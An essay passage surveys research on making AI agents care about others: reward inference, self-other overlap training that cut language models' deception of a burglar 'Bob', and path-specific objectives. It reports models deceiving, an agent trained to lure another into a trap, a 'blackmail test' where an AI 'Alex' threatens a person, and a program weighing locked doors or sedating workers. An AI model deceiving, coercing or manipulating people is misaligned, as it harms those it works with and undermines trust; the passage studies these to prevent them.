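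Bussmann and colleagues call their approach a version of the golden rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you. They call the alternative, treating others as *they* would want, the platinum rule, and it requires the agent to learn what others want. *EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that infers another agent's rewards from its behaviour and then maximises a weighted sum of those rewards and its own. In one test environment, only the learning agent can open a door that blocks the other from its food, and it receives a small penalty for doing so.

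An agent that infers others' rewards can care about needs it doesn't share, but it can also misread those needs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer what someone wants from their behaviour without knowing how rational they are. For example, the agent may conclude that an exhausted worker enjoys his work when he keeps going because he fears losing his job.

The original method also had practical limits. The designers wrote the code that swapped the robot and the cat, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method only on small grids with one other creature. They suggest that with several others, an agent could average their values or consider only the worst-off one, which would bring it closer to an ethics that gives priority to suffering.

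### Representing self and other alike

A designer can train an agent to represent itself and others in similar ways, instead of having it imagine itself in another's place. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) took this idea from neuroscience in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. In brain scans, people who have made extreme sacrifices for others show more overlap than usual between their responses to their own distress and to another person's, while people with psychopathic traits show less.

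The researchers tested the idea on deception by giving a language model a scenario set in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item and another an expensive one. In the scenario, the model wants to steal the expensive item, and Bob asks which room that item is in. If the model points to the wrong room, the researchers count this as deception.

For training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, recorded its activations at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets of activations. The prompts never told the model to be honest. The table shows how often three open models deceived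 Bob, with the results after training averaged over five runs.

| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, before | Treasure hunt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0% |

The treasure hunt was a new story that didn't closely resemble the training prompts. The two larger models became completely honest in it, while the smallest hardly changed. The training slightly lowered the larger models' scores on a general test of ability.

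Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob by asking where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two models always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95% of the time. It is less clear that the training always changed the models as the theory predicts. In Gemma, the researchers' first measure, averaged across its layers, showed no reduction in the difference between self and other. They found a reduction only when they looked at a different set of layers.

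These results concern honesty and don't show that the models cared about Bob. A model that processes Bob's request like its own will point him to the expensive item, because it would point itself there, even if it doesn't want him to succeed. Bob is a burglar, so honesty helps him steal, and a model that cared about the owner might have sent him to the wrong room.

More generally, overlap may not produce concern, because at most it extends to Bob the weight the model gives its own distress, and that weight may be zero. Concern also requires distinguishing who is upset, and the training could blur that distinction. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the speaker's emotions and the other party's separately, which helps it keep track of who is upset.

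Carauleanu and colleagues' second experiment raises this doubt more sharply. A blue agent could tell which of two landmarks was the goal. A red agent couldn't, so it followed the blue one. The researchers first trained the blue agent to lure the red agent to the fake landmark, where it would be trapped. They then kept rewarding the blue agent for this, but also trained it to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was nearby. It began to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

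Here "self" meant that the red agent was out of sight, and "other" meant that it was close. Training the blue agent to represent the two situations alike teaches it to act as if it were alone. It stops exploiting the red agent, but perhaps only because it notices the red agent less. Researchers could test whether overlap produces concern by offering a trained agent the chance to give up some reward to free a red agent that was already trapped.

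### Ignoring an effect on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to ignore part of what it knows about a person. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify what we want for them and easy for an agent to do damage by deliberately influencing them. One example is a person's political beliefs. Few people would want a designer to decide which beliefs a news app should reward, but an app that maximises clicks may still have a reason to change its users' beliefs.

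The proposed solution changes how the agent scores its actions. The designer chooses a default action and estimates what the delicate part of the world would be like if the agent took that action. The agent then scores every action as though the delicate part would turn out that way regardless. The agent has nothing to gain by influencing that part, because its score leaves out the effects of doing so.

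Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new agent scores each action as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing doesn't raise its score, and it goes the long way.

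The same method could stop an agent from pursuing its goals through someone's fear. In the blackmail test, Alex's threat would work only by frightening Kyle. If Alex scored the threat as though Kyle would feel the same as when Alex simply handled the company's email, Alex would expect to gain nothing from the threat. Alex could still model Kyle's feelings accurately, but it would have no reason to use that model against him.

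An agent can avoid using a person's suffering without caring about it. If the person on the path falls into the river by accident, the ice-cream agent takes the short way and collects its 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to changes it didn't seek. But its objective gives it no reason to stop and help.

The agent may also do harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. With the new objective, users' preferences changed more slowly, and the system's recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the preferences still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the system chose topics at random. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing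 it are unlikely to do harm.

The warehouse workers' suffering isn't stable in this sense, because the hard pace hurts them whether or not their pain helps the program score higher. If the designer makes the gentle pace the default, the program scores every option as though suffering will be 2, which raises the hard pace's score to 112. The table compares this program with the indifferent one and with a third that scores output the same way but also subtracts 5 units for each point of suffering it actually expects to cause.

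| Option | Indifferent | Ignores suffering's effect on output | Also subtracts 5 per point of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pace | 88 | 112 | 72 |
| Gentle pace | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| Locked doors | 110 | 110 | 65 |

The second program leaves the doors open, since it gains nothing by stopping walkouts, but it sets the hard pace. In one respect it treats workers worse than the indifferent program does. When each point of suffering adds six percentage points to the chance of a walkout and the doors have to stay open, the indifferent program switches to the gentle pace to keep its workers. The second program keeps the hard pace, because its designer has removed its only reason to treat them gently.

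The third program chooses the gentle pace. Farquhar and colleagues define their objectives for any set of causal paths, so a designer can exclude the path from suffering through walkouts to output and keep a direct one from suffering to utility. But the penalty on suffering must exceed 4.5 units per point before the gentle pace scores higher than the hard one, compared with 0.5 for a program that also counts the output it loses to walkouts.

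Excluding a path is difficult outside a simulation. The designer needs a correct causal diagram and an estimate of how people would have felt if the agent had acted differently, and Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe. A designer has less reason to keep suffering out of the objective than political belief, since almost everyone agrees that less suffering is better. But once suffering is in the objective, the program again has an incentive to control what the workers feel, which it can do by sedating them as well as by slowing the pace of work.
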